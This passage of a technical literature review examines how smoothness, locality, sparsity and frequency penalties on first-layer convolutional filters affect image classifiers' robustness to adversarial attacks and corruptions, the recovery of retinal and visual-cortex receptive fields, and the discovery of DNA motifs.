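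They filled in missing neighbours at the kernel's border by repeating the edge values. With this padding, smoothing a row of three weights multiplies a flat pattern (1, 1, 1) by 1 + 2ρ, a slope (1, 0, −1) by 1 + ρ and a bend (1, −2, 1) by 1 − ρ, so the bend disappears at ρ = 1. In a 3 × 3 kernel at ρ = 1, smoothing makes a flat pattern nine times as large and removes five of the nine independent patterns.

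The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.03 is about 8 on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. The FGSM attack changes every pixel by ε in a single step that raises the loss, while PGD takes several smaller steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within ε.

| Training | ρ | Clean | FGSM 0.03 | FGSM 0.06 | FGSM 0.09 | PGD 0.03 | PGD 0.06 | PGD 0.09 |
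|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 85.6 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 81.5 | 14.9 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 74.3 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 67.4 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 63.1 | 17.1 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial | 0 | 70.7 | 43.5 | 23.2 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
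| Adversarial | 0.10 | 69.1 | 41.2 | 19.2 | 10.9 | 37.9 | 13.0 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial | 0.25 | 66.7 | 38.5 | 17.6 | 9.7 | 35.2 | 11.6 | 4.0 |
| Adversarial | 0.50 | 65.3 | 36.5 | 18.0 | 10.6 | 33.4 | 12.1 | 6.2 |
| Adversarial | 1.00 | 63.8 | 35.6 | 22.3 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 17.5 | 13.1 |

Full smoothing lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy by 22.5 points and raised its accuracy under the weakest PGD attack by 8.3 points, to 8.6%, which is still below the 10% expected from random guessing. Part of the loss on clean images may be unrelated to frequency, because the later layers had learned to work with kernels of a different size and shape. A penalty during training would let those layers adapt.

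Smoothing lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack at ε = 0.03, the limit used in its training. At full strength, smoothing helped this network mostly at larger limits. Wang and colleagues say that the smoothed ordinary network outperforms the unsmoothed adversarially trained one at ε = 0.09, which is true under PGD (7.8% against 3.8%) but not under FGSM (12.7% against 13.7%).

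They tried only FGSM and PGD attacks, and the last columns give some reason for caution. The fully smoothed ordinary network has 7.8% accuracy at both ε = 0.06 and ε = 0.09, even though the larger limit gives the attacker much more freedom. The network may be robust to the larger changes, or the attacks may have failed to find changes that would lower its accuracy further. Only a different attack could distinguish these explanations.

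Smooth kernels aren't necessary for robustness either. *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared 3 × 3 kernels from 71 public robust models with those of ordinary models of the same design. The robust models' first layers consistently contained kernels that can remove part of a perturbation. Many of these kernels work by thresholding and are hardly smooth, according to a later paper co-written by Gavrikov and Keuper. In an idealised example, a ReLU unit with the kernel (0, 1, 0) and an offset of −0.1 outputs zero until a pixel's brightness exceeds 0.1, so it ignores small changes to a black background. The kernel passes every frequency equally, so the protection comes from the offset and the ReLU.

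### Restricting frequencies during training

That later paper, *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization* (Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2023), puts the restriction into the loss. It writes every kernel as a weighted sum of cosine patterns. For a row of three weights, these are the flat pattern, the slope and the bend described above. The penalty grows with the coefficients of the finest patterns and with the strength of the next-coarsest patterns relative to the flat one. Like an ordinary smoothness penalty, it acts most strongly on fine patterns.

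Lukasik and colleagues apply the penalty to the early layers because they measured a difference there. In two modern classifiers trained on ImageNet, the early layers used all frequencies about equally or favoured the high ones, while the deeper layers favoured the low ones. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the early layers of one of these designs moved towards low frequencies within the first stages.

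They report better resistance to attacks and corruptions on six datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, without training on attacked images. They expect protection only against very small perturbations, and say it should not be compared with the protection from adversarial training, which can be used alongside their method. They also warn that testing against a single attack can mislead, and describe AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, as a more reliable benchmark. Wang and colleagues did not run that kind of test on their smoothed networks in the original paper.

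Guo and Ouyang (2020), in *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization*, train a mask along with the network's weights to select which frequencies its convolutions keep. A convolution multiplies each frequency in its input by the kernel's response at that frequency. The mask then multiplies the result by zero or one, and a zero has the same effect as removing that frequency from the kernel. The mask removed 69% of the frequencies in the earliest layer they list and under 2% in the last.

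| CIFAR-10 images | Ordinary training | With learned masks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| Impulse noise | 50.4% | 57.3% |
| Fog | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| Contrast | 70.9% | 73.4% |

These results would be more convincing if the paper compared the method with noise augmentation and adversarial training, but the table rows for both contain only their names. Guo and Ouyang also list defence against adversarial perturbations as a benefit, but report no accuracy under attack. The masks can remove low frequencies as well as high ones, so the experiment is stronger evidence that selecting frequencies helps than that smoothness does.

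### Smoothing the outputs instead of the weights

A penalty can also act on the first layer's activations, the map of outputs that each kernel produces as it moves across an image. This changes the weights only indirectly, by an amount that depends on the images. For an image that jumps once from 0 to 1, the total variation of the output is 1 for the averaging kernel and 4/3 for the comparing kernel, so the two penalties are similar. On the alternating image, each step between neighbouring outputs is 2/3 for the averaging kernel and 8/3 for the comparing kernel. A penalty on activations therefore discourages rough kernels mainly when the training images contain fine texture. Lukasik and colleagues prefer to penalise weights because the effect then doesn't depend on the frequencies in the data.

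In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) added the total variation of the first layer's outputs to the loss. They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on clean images and on images with 15 types of corruption, each at five severity levels. Most of their networks used AugMix, which augments the training data by blending several altered copies of each image.

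| Training | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2% | 49.9% |
| AugMix | 11.8% | 40.9% |
| AugMix and total variation | 14.8% | 35.9% |
| AugMix, then noisy and blurred images | 13.2% | 32.5% |
| AugMix and total variation, then noisy and blurred images | 16.0% | 31.5% |

The penalty reduced errors on corrupted images by 5 points but increased them by 3 points on clean ones. When Saikia and colleagues tried it on different layers, it protected best against high-frequency corruptions in the first layer and helped less in deeper ones. This is the most direct evidence that the first layer is the right place for smoothing, though it concerns smoothing outputs rather than weights.

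A short period of extra training on noisy and blurred images did better than the penalty on both measures. The comparison is slightly unfair because the test corruptions also include noise and blur, which the network with the penalty had not seen in training. On clean images, the penalty raised the error of a DenseNet by 2.9 points but slightly lowered that of a small MNasNet.

*BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) used the same penalty to defend against an attack that puts black and white stickers on stop signs. The stickers cause sharp spikes in the first layer's outputs, and total variation discourages such spikes. The attacker knew the network's weights and tried to make it classify 40 images of stop signs as each of 17 other signs. The table gives the success rate for the most successful target. In the last column, the attacker also took the defence into account, by adding the same penalty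 to the attack's loss or, against the blur layer, by using only low-frequency changes.

| Defence | Accuracy on test signs | Attack succeeds | Adapted attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | not applicable |
| Total variation of outputs | 85.6% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Penalty on outputs' departure from their local average | 84.5% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Added 5 × 5 blur layer | 86.3% | 47.5% | 75% |

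The defence that looked best at first lost almost half its advantage once the attacker adapted to it. Total variation remained effective against the adapted attack, although the test used 40 images, so a difference of 2.5 percentage points is just one stop sign. When Raju and Lipasti allowed small changes to any pixel, using PGD at 8/255, the attack succeeded every time against every smoothing defence. Total variation thus protected this network against a sticker but not against a perturbation spread over the whole image.

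### A comparison on a late layer

*Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity* (Truong and Hasson, 2025) compares a weight penalty with an activation penalty in the same network. The units of a late, fully connected layer sit on an 11 × 11 grid. The weight penalty is the average distance between the incoming weights of neighbouring units. The activation penalty is lower when neighbouring units respond to the same images. As in *Beyond topography*, neither penalty smooths the pattern inside a filter.

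The experiments used ten networks trained at each of six penalty strengths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, along with ten networks trained without a spatial penalty. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78% without a penalty, 77% to 78% with the activation penalty and 74% to 77% with the weight penalty. Adding random noise to the weights from the grid to the output reduced accuracy on MNIST by 5% to 10% with the weight penalty and by 10% to 20% with the activation penalty. Networks without a penalty also lost more accuracy than those with the weight penalty.

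The results were weaker for noise in the images. The weight penalty generally did better than the activation penalty on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it did so only when the noise was strong. The weight penalty matched or beat the networks without a penalty only at its greatest strength, and those comparisons are relative to each network's accuracy on clean images. Truong and Hasson did not test adversarial attacks.

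The activation penalty also unintentionally made the map of activity less smooth than it was without any penalty, because it produced pairs of units with almost identical responses next to units with quite different ones. The weight penalty produced smooth maps. A local penalty on activations can therefore be low even when the layout is not what the researcher intended, which is a reason to inspect the filters as well as the value of the penalty.

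### Does smoothing trade one weakness for another?

The averaging kernel removes most of an alternating pattern but fully preserves changes in overall brightness, so a smooth first layer might move the network's weakness to low frequencies. Consistent with this, Saikia and colleagues found that total variation improved accuracy on all the corruptions that affect fine detail but reduced it on fog, brightness and contrast. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) similarly reports that its regulariser, which does not act on kernel smoothness, shifted networks towards low frequencies and helped most against high-frequency corruptions.

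Attackers can exploit the same weakness. With Raju and Lipasti's 5 × 5 blur layer, restricting the attack to low frequencies raised its success rate from 47.5% to 75%. With a wider 7 × 7 layer, the rate was lower, between 20% and 35% depending on how narrow the frequency range was. Lukasik and colleagues cite several studies in which the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depended on the dataset and were not mainly high.

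Relying more on low frequencies can even hurt a network that has already had adversarial training. In *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2023) find that such networks depend heavily on low frequencies, and they attribute the networks' poor accuracy on clean images to this. According to Lukasik and colleagues, the method in that paper amplifies high frequencies and raises accuracy under attack, but somewhat lowers accuracy on clean images.

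Guo and Ouyang's masks improved accuracy on fog and contrast as well as on noise, so restricting frequencies does not always trade one kind of robustness for another. Saikia and colleagues addressed this trade-off by averaging the predictions of two networks, only one of which had the total-variation penalty. On the full ImageNet test, this pair misclassified 23.6% of clean images, compared with 24.0% for a pair without the penalty, and its corruption error, measured relative to AlexNet's, was 49.7 compared with 51.9. It did equally well on fog and contrast and slightly better on brightness, so the second network made up for the penalized network's weakness at low frequencies. However, this method requires running two networks for every image.

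## Do the penalties recover the receptive fields of real neurons?

In models of neurons, spatial penalties let researchers estimate a receptive field from a much shorter recording. In the retina, longer recordings and direct measurements of other cells support the position and compact shape of the resulting filters. What each filter represents is less certain, since one compact filter may stand for several cells. The main models of visual cortex also use these penalties, but the studies behind them did not test how the penalties affect the first layer.

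### What a neuron's filter can be checked against

To model a neuron, researchers show an animal, or a piece of retina in a dish, a rapid series of images and count the electrical pulses, or spikes, that the neuron fires after each one. They train a small network to predict those counts. The simplest network has a single unit, whose filter is an estimate of the neuron's receptive field. A positive weight on a pixel means the neuron fires more when that pixel gets brighter.

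Many experiments use white noise, in which every pixel varies independently. The best unpenalised filter is then proportional to the spike-triggered average, the average of the images that came just before a spike. Filters in image classifiers can become local partly because neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated. White noise has no such correlations, so if a filter fitted to it is local, the locality has to come from the neuron or from the penalty.

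A neuron's filter, unlike a classifier's, has a true value to compare estimates with. Researchers can simulate a neuron with a known filter and see whether their method finds it, or compare an estimate from one minute of recording with one from 20 minutes. In the retina they can also check estimates against anatomy. Photoreceptors detect light and pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibres lead to the brain. Anatomists know roughly how many bipolar cells supply a ganglion cell, and a fine electrode can record from a bipolar cell directly.

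### Learning where the filter lies

A locality penalty needs a centre and a width, and a smoothness penalty needs a strength. The method in Park and Pillow (2011), in *Receptive Field Inference with Localized Priors*, called automatic locality determination, learns such settings from the recording. For a row of weights, it gives the weight at position i a prior variance of

c × exp(−(i − μ)² / (2s²))

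where μ is the centre of the region, s is its width and c sets the overall scale. A smaller prior variance means stronger weight decay. With s = 3, the decay is 1.6 times as strong three pixels from the centre as at the centre, 7.4 times as strong at six pixels and 90 times as strong at nine.

A second bell-shaped curve does the same for frequencies, so that waves outside a certain range of fineness shrink most. This range can exclude coarse waves as well as fine ones. An ordinary smoothness penalty always spares the flat pattern, but many visual neurons have a positive centre and a negative surround that nearly cancel, so their filters contain little of it. Park and Pillow combine the two curves into one table of expected variances and covariances:

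Σ = S^½ Fᵀ G F S^½

Here S holds the variances by position, G holds the variances by frequency, and F is the Fourier transform, which expresses a filter as a sum of waves. The penalty is proportional to θᵀ Σ⁻¹ θ, the same form that Feinman and Lake used for kernels. Feinman and Lake estimated Σ from other trained networks, while Park and Pillow estimated it from the neuron's own responses.

They choose μ, s and the other settings by maximising the evidence, which is the probability of the recorded responses averaged over all the filters that the prior allows. For example, suppose the unpenalised estimate of a single weight has an error variance of 0.01. The evidence is highest when the prior variance equals the squared estimate minus 0.01, or zero if that is negative. An estimate of 0.5 gives a prior variance of 0.24, which shrinks the weight to 0.48. An estimate of 0.05 could easily be noise,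 so it gets a prior variance of zero, which sets the weight to zero.

An older method, automatic relevance determination, decides separately for each weight whether to shrink it to zero, which produces filters that are sparse but not smooth. Automatic locality determination decides for a whole region, so it can keep a faint weight near the centre of the receptive field while removing an equally faint one far away. It also chooses its settings without holding out any of the recording.

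Such a method might impose a compact shape on a neuron that lacks one. Park and Pillow tested this on six simulated filters, including a grid of separate patches, a disc of random weights and a whole image of random weights. Their method had the lowest error on five. On the image of random weights, it did as well as weight decay, which is the right prior for that case. When the responses show no sign of locality, the fitted region grows until the penalty is close to weight decay.

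The saving in data depends on the images. For a simulated neuron with a striped filter, unpenalised regression and weight decay both needed about four times as much data to reach the same error with white-noise images, and 20 to 30 times as much with noise that had the correlations of natural scenes, because such images contain little fine detail. A prior for smoothness alone came closest, with errors up to about 1.8 times as large.

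Park and Pillow then fitted filters with 256 weights each to recordings from 16 simple cells in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. Unpenalised regression needed five times as much data to predict new responses as well as their method did with 30 seconds of data, and the smoothness prior needed 1.7 times as much. Most of the reduction in data therefore came from smoothness, and a smaller part from locality.

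For six retinal ganglion cells with 2,500 weights each, filters estimated from one minute of data were compared with unpenalised filters estimated from 20 minutes. The squared error without a penalty was 18 times that with automatic locality determination, and the error with weight decay was about six times as large. The 20-minute filters contain some noise, but no penalty shaped them, so their agreement with the one-minute estimates from automatic locality determination is good evidence that this penalty removed noise and kept the real pattern.

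### When one filter is not enough

Even a well-estimated filter can mislead if the neuron combines several inputs. Some ganglion cells, common in rodents, fire both when the light gets brighter and when it gets darker. Suppose such a cell has two inputs, with weights of +1 and −1 on the change in brightness x. The inputs would always cancel if the cell simply added them, but if each first passes through a ReLU, the total is |x| and the cell responds to both kinds of change. The spike-triggered average for this cell is zero if increases and decreases are equally common, so it shows neither response.

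The nonlinear input model of McFarland and colleagues therefore gives each neuron several filters:

rate = F( Σ_i w_i × f_i(filter_i · stimulus) )

Each f_i is a function such as the ReLU, and F converts the total into a firing rate. Each w_i is either +1 or −1, so each filter's output either excites or inhibits the neuron. Training alternates between fitting the filters and fitting the shapes of the f_i.

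McFarland and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated cell whose two inputs have different time courses. The spike-triggered average resembled the average of the two true filters. A second technique, spike-triggered covariance, finds directions in which the images before spikes vary unusually much or little. Together, the two techniques identified a plane containing both true filters, but neither of its two axes matched either filter. Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) report in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* that the nonlinear input model does recover the parameters of a simulated cell with two pathways.

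In that case the functions f_i make the two filters distinguishable. The model's smoothness and sparseness terms instead reduce the noise in each filter when there are too many weights for the data, as in the model of a cat neuron, which has 3,200 weights per filter. These terms are easy to add to the loss because the model assigns a probability to every spike count. The model also works with natural images, whose correlations can bias methods based on spike-triggered measurements.

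Maheswaranathan and colleagues fitted a similar model to 23 ganglion cells from salamander retina and compared its first-layer filters, which neuroscientists call subunits, with recordings from inside bipolar cells. Each cell's data were its responses to 40 minutes of flickering bars. They found that some penalty was critical to prevent overfitting, and used both L1 and the nuclear norm, which encourages a filter over space and time to consist of one or a few spatial patterns, each varying in strength over time.

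The model predicted spikes 53% better than a model with one filter per cell. Its subunits had a centre and an opposing surround, and were about as wide as the receptive fields of recorded bipolar cells. On a measure of how far a filter departs from a single pattern in space and time, where 1 means no departure, the subunits averaged 1.39 and the recorded cells 1.28. The subunits' higher score suggests that the nuclear norm did not make the filters artificially simple. The comparison concerns typical size and shape, so it does not match individual subunits to individual bipolar cells.

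### The subunits of retinal ganglion cells

Among these neuron studies, the most direct comparison of first-layer penalties comes from Shah and colleagues. They recorded from macaque retina with 512 electrodes and concentrated on OFF parasol cells, a type of ganglion cell that responds to darkening. Their model predicts a firing rate of

g( Σ_n w_n × exp(filter_n · image) )

where g is a function that levels off at high values. To find the filters, they first ignore g and sort the images that preceded spikes into overlapping clusters, one for each subunit:

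1. For every such image, calculate each subunit's share of w_n × exp(filter_n · image). If two subunits have equal w and their filters give 2 and 0, the shares are 88% and 12%.
2. Replace each filter with the average of the images, weighted by that subunit's shares.
3. If there is a penalty, apply its thresholding step to the filter.
4. Update the weights w_n and repeat.

With 24 minutes of white noise made of coarse pixels, this procedure gave compact subunits without any penalty. The subunits covered the ganglion cell's receptive field with small gaps and modest overlaps. Models with four to six subunits per cell usually predicted held-out responses best. White noise has no correlations between pixels and the fit had no spatial term, so the compactness had to come from the cells.

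Shah and colleagues then made the problem harder by shortening the recording to three minutes and, in a separate test, by using pixels 2.5 times finer, which put about six times as many weights in the same area. Finer pixels also lower the firing rate, because each pixel has less effect on the cell. The table describes the five subunits they fitted to example cells.

| Recording | No penalty | L1 | Locally normalised L1 |
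|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse pixels, 3 minutes | noisy and spread out | compact, with stray pixels | compact, with fewer stray pixels |
| Fine pixels, 97 minutes | one copy of the whole receptive field and four noisy filters | compact, with stray pixels | compact, with fewer stray pixels |

In both cases, the penalised subunits lay in the same places as the unpenalised ones from 24 minutes of coarse noise. The penalties therefore recovered positions that could also be found without them from a longer or easier recording. The L1 penalty was enough for this, although it does not depend on the positions of the weights.

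The locally normalised penalty and a stronger L1 penalty both remove the stray pixels, but the stronger L1 penalty also shrinks the real subunits. Shah and colleagues report that this made predictions less accurate, and that the locally normalised penalty had much less effect on subunit size.

Researchers use a subunit's size to judge whether it could be a bipolar cell. Spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorisation, a competing method, produced subunits that matched measured bipolar cells in salamander retina, but Shah and colleagues caution that this comparison relied on a setting that trades sparseness against accuracy and can change the subunits' size. Zapp, Khani and colleagues, in *Accelerated spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization reveals coordinated ganglion cell subunit mosaics*, have since applied a faster form of the method to primate retina. The same concern applies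 to the L1 penalty in the model of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, although they chose its strength by predictive accuracy rather than by the match to bipolar cells.

Shah and colleagues measured prediction by averaging the held-out log-likelihood over 91 cells after different amounts of training data. The locally normalised penalty gave more accurate predictions than L1, but they show the difference only in a graph, without numerical values. The graph has no curve for unpenalised fits, so it doesn't show how much either penalty improves prediction.

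### Is a subunit a bipolar cell?

The subunits were in plausible places, but they were larger and fewer than expected from the anatomy of bipolar cells. To find out why, Shah and colleagues simulated a ganglion cell with 64 photoreceptors and 12 bipolar cells, and gave it 24 minutes of white noise with pixels as coarse as in the experiment. The method found fewer than 12 subunits, each covering several neighbouring bipolar cells. The description of this test mentions no penalty, so the test does not compare L1 with the locally normalised version. It shows that a compact, clean filter can merge several real cells when the pixels are too coarse to separate them, and that a cleaner-looking filter would not reveal the error.

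A second experiment tested whether the subunits reflect how the cell actually behaves. Shah and colleagues took white noise and subtracted the part that a single filter would respond to. If the filter is (1, 1) and the image is (3, 1), for example, that part is (2, 2). The filter's response to the remainder, (1, −1), is zero. A model with one filter therefore predicts no response to such images, but the cells fired reliably.

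In three retinas, the single-filter model's predictions correlated with the recorded responses at only 0.02, 0.12 and 0.03. Adding subunits improved the predictions until there were about four to six. Shah and colleagues had learned these subunits from ordinary white noise without a penalty, and they adjusted only the subunits' scale and the output function to the new images. The result supports dividing the receptive field into several parts, but it doesn't show which penalty best identifies the borders between them.

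Neighbouring ganglion cells should receive input from some of the same bipolar cells, which allows another check. In one recording, 14% of subunits lay very close to a subunit of a different ganglion cell, compared with the 9% expected from the spacing within cells. Shah and colleagues then used the locally normalised penalty to fit four neighbouring cells together. Twelve shared subunits predicted the responses about as well as 15 separate ones, and 15 shared subunits did better. This fits the idea that some subunits represent inputs common to several cells.

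They also tested a strict constraint, using a convolutional version of the model in which all subunits had the same 4 × 4 filter at different positions. This version predicted better than one with a separate filter for each subunit after short recordings, but worse after longer ones. Both versions used the locally normalised penalty. Real subunits are evidently similar enough for the constraint to help when data are scarce, but different enough for it to harm predictions when there are more data.

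The method failed when Shah and colleagues tried to learn subunits directly from natural images. All the subunits came out almost identical to the whole receptive field, probably because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The researchers therefore learned the subunit filters from white noise and used the natural images only to adjust the rest of the model.

### Pooling neurons instead of penalising each one

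Many models of visual cortex learn from natural images and share convolutional kernels between neurons to compensate for limited data. The only weights specific to each neuron are then its readout, which selects positions and kernels. This sharing can make a filter less noisy without a spatial penalty.

Klindt and colleagues simulated 1,000 neurons that had the same 17 × 17 filter, with a centre and an opposing surround, at different positions. A shared kernel learned from 256 images looked much cleaner than the filters that weight decay produced for single neurons from 4,096 images. But the shared model explained 55% of the predictable variation in the responses, compared with 65% for weight decay. Its kernel was accurate, but it had not yet located each neuron correctly. A model with cleaner filters can therefore predict responses less well than one with noisier filters if another part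 of its network limits accuracy.

A penalty on the readout can also determine the shape of the first-layer kernels, although it does not act on them directly. Take a linear model with two types of neuron, whose true kernels a and b give uncorrelated outputs of equal variance. The mixed kernels (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 predict every neuron as well as a and b do. But each neuron then needs two readout weights of size 0.71 instead of a single weight of 1, which raises its L1 penalty from 1 to 1.41. L1 on the readout therefore favours the true kernels. In a simulation of this kind, Klindt and colleagues found that each kernel became the average filter of one cell type.

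Klindt and colleagues used three recordings from mouse visual cortex, each with 55 to 103 neurons and at most 1,800 training images. Their best models had 48 first-layer kernels of 13 × 13 pixels, or 8,112 weights if the images have one channel. Because the recordings were so limited, Klindt and colleagues added a squared-Laplacian smoothness penalty and a group-sparsity penalty on the kernels. They describe the group-sparsity penalty as selecting a few feature maps from the previous layer, but the printed formula groups weights by their position in the kernel, so it would switch off positions instead.

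Their main results table compares different readouts, so it does not show whether either penalty helped. The average correlation with the neurons' responses was 0.50 with their readout, which separates position from kernel type, and 0.43 with a fully connected one. A model with a single filter per neuron reached 0.36.

Ecker, Sinz and colleagues (2018), in *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex*, used the same penalties in a model of about 6,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. They made the smoothness penalty twice as strong in the first layer, which had 13 × 13 kernels, as in the later layers, which had 5 × 5 kernels. They applied group sparsity only to the later layers. They also built each kernel from a fixed set of smooth patterns, so that the network could reuse it at eight orientations. By their formula, a 13 × 13 kernel is built from 91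 such patterns instead of 169 separate pixels, which restricts its shape whatever the penalty strength.

Removing the sparsity penalty on the readout's kernel weights lowered the average correlation from 0.47 to 0.27. Ecker and colleagues report no comparable test of the first layer's smoothness penalty, so smooth kernels in this model could come from the penalty, the fixed patterns or the neurons themselves.

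### What happens when the penalties are removed

Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, removed penalties one at a time, but from the readout. They recorded 166 usable neurons in the primary visual cortex of two monkeys. Their first model passed each image through VGG-19, a network already trained to classify photographs, and learned only the readout, which predicts each neuron's response from the outputs of one layer. Each neuron had 25,600 readout weights but fewer than 6,000 training images, so the fit relied heavily on the penalties. The score in the table is the share of the image-driven variation in responses that the model explained.

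| Penalties on the readout | Score | Appearance of the readout weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, smoothness and group sparsity | 0.52 | localised and smooth |
| Without smoothness | 0.51 | sparse, less localised, not smooth |
| Without group sparsity | 0.51 | not described |
| Without sparsity | 0.49 | smooth but spread out |
| None | 0.33 | noisy |

Removing all three penalties lowered the score by 19 points, but removing any one of them lowered it by at most three, because the other two could largely replace it. Sparsity mattered most. The smoothness penalty noticeably changed how the weights looked but changed the score by only one point. Cadena and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for another model, built on a fixed set of striped filters, and left out smoothness and group sparsity because those penalties mainly make a model easier to interpret.

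None of this tests a penalty on first-layer kernels, because Cadena and colleagues left VGG-19's kernels unchanged. They also trained all the layers of a second model on the neurons' responses, with a smoothness penalty on the 13 × 13 kernels of the first layer and group sparsity on the later layers. Their images were greyscale, so the first layer had only one input channel and no penalty could have selected among channels there. This model scored 0.50, but they did not train a version without the smoothness penalty for comparison.

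They also fitted a single filter to each neuron, with penalties for both smoothness and sparsity. The filter represents the neuron's receptive field most clearly in this model, but the model explained only 16% of the variation due to the images. The first layer of VGG-19 explained only 31%, and its fifth layer explained the most. A smooth, sparse filter can therefore be a good estimate of the linear part of a neuron's response and still leave most of the response unexplained.

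In the deeper models, a first-layer kernel describes an early processing stage that many neurons share, rather than the receptive field of one recorded neuron. That stage may be in the retina or in the thalamus, which relays signals from the retina to the cortex. Cadena and colleagues suggest that the early layers of their networks may describe those areas better than they describe the cortex. To test whether the smoothness penalty makes such kernels more accurate, researchers would have to compare kernels learned with and without it to recordings from those areas, much as Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared their subunits to bipolar cells.

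## Do the penalties make filters spell out DNA motifs?

In the best-documented case, the penalties do make filters spell out DNA motifs. Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, put two penalties on the first layer of a DNA model. Its filters matched 17 of the 18 motifs expected in real data, while an ordinary convolutional network's filters matched 11. How much the penalties contributed is less clear, because changing a network's architecture can have a similar effect.

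### Reading a filter as a motif

A motif is a short DNA pattern that a particular protein binds, often to switch a gene on or off. Biologists measure where a protein binds, train a network to predict those places from the DNA sequence, and then try to find out which motifs the network uses.

The network receives DNA as four channels, one per letter. At each position, the channel of the letter present is 1 and the other three are 0. A first-layer filter has four weights for every position it covers, and it slides along the sequence. This one detects GATA:

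```
      1  2  3  4
A     0  1  0  1
C     0  0  0  0
G     1  0  0  0
T     0  0  1  0
```

The filter's sum is 4 where the sequence is GATA and 3 where one letter differs. A smoothness penalty would be a poor choice because neighbouring letters in a motif need not be alike. The squared differences along the rows add up to 6 for this filter and to 0 for one that detects AAAA.

An L1 penalty suits DNA better, partly because the one-hot coding doesn't fully determine a filter's weights. Exactly one channel is 1 at each position, so adding the same number to all four weights there changes the sum equally for every sequence, and the unit's bias can cancel the change. The weights (3, 1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) can therefore give identical predictions. Their L1 penalties are 6, 2 and 3, so L1 favours the second version, in which only one letter has a nonzero weight. Weight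 decay favours the third. Without a penalty, plain gradient descent changes the average weight at every position by the same amount, so the initial random differences between those averages remain, as random weights do on the constant pixels of MNIST.

A hard constraint can remove this freedom too. *Multinomial Convolutions for Joint Modeling of Regulatory Motifs and Sequence Activity Readouts* turns the four weights at each position into probabilities that add up to 1, then scores each letter by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to its background frequency. If G has probability 0.7 and a background frequency of 0.25, it scores ln(0.7/0.25), or about 1.03.

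Many researchers infer a filter's motif from the sequences that activate it, rather than from its weights. *Basset*, a network that predicts which DNA is accessible to proteins, collects the stretches of sequence that raise a filter's output above half its maximum and counts the letters at each position. The program Tomtom then compares the result with a database of known motifs. For a stricter test, researchers plant known motifs in random DNA, so they know what the network should find. *Interpretable Convolution Methods for Learning Genomic Sequence Motifs* objects that inferring motifs from activating sequences often discards the weights, and that the filters tend to be highly redundant.

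### One motif spread over several filters

A filter can be tidy and still contain only part of a motif. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, illustrate this with one filter for CAC and another for GTG. Together, they can identify CACGTG, GTGCAC, and CAC followed by GTG after a three-letter gap, as long as the second layer checks the order and spacing of their outputs.

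To see when this happens, Koo and Eddy planted motifs for 12 proteins in random sequences of 200 letters and trained networks to identify which motifs were present. Each network had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 positions wide, followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest output in each window. A wide window discards exact positions, so the second layer cannot reliably join fragments. The prediction score in the table is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the network ranks a sequence with the motif above one without it.

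| Pooling window | Prediction score | Filters matching any database motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% |

The networks with pooling windows of 1 and 25 predicted equally well, although almost none of the first-layer filters in the network with a window of 1 matched a planted motif. Its second layer combined the motif fragments, and 85% of the filters there matched. The table also shows that a database match is weak evidence, because without pooling, 24% of the first-layer filters resembled some known motif but hardly any resembled one that was in the data. All the networks had the same very mild weight decay, so the penalty cannot explain the differences.

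On real DNA, pooling with a window of 25 raised the share of filters matching a relevant motif from 2% to 75%, but slightly lowered the score, from 0.918 to 0.903. With 120 filters and the same window, the score rose to 0.920, though Koo and Eddy did not report an unpooled network of that size for comparison. The match rates they report for the larger networks, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for the synthetic data, which looks like a copying error.

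### Penalising overlap

L1 can remove stray weights from a filter, but it acts on each weight separately and cannot stop two filters from sharing a motif. Tseng and colleagues therefore combined it with an overlap penalty. At every position in a sequence, they take the filter with the largest output, a, and compare it with every other filter, b, at each place where b's window overlaps a's. Each comparison adds

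output of b × Σ |weights of a in the overlap| × Σ |weights of b in the overlap|

Suppose two filters, each four positions wide, must detect the motif GATA. Their nonzero weights are all 1, and their offsets make each filter output 1 when all its letters match and 0 otherwise. In the table, a dot marks a position with no weight, and the overlap penalty counts once for a pair of filters that both fire on the motif.

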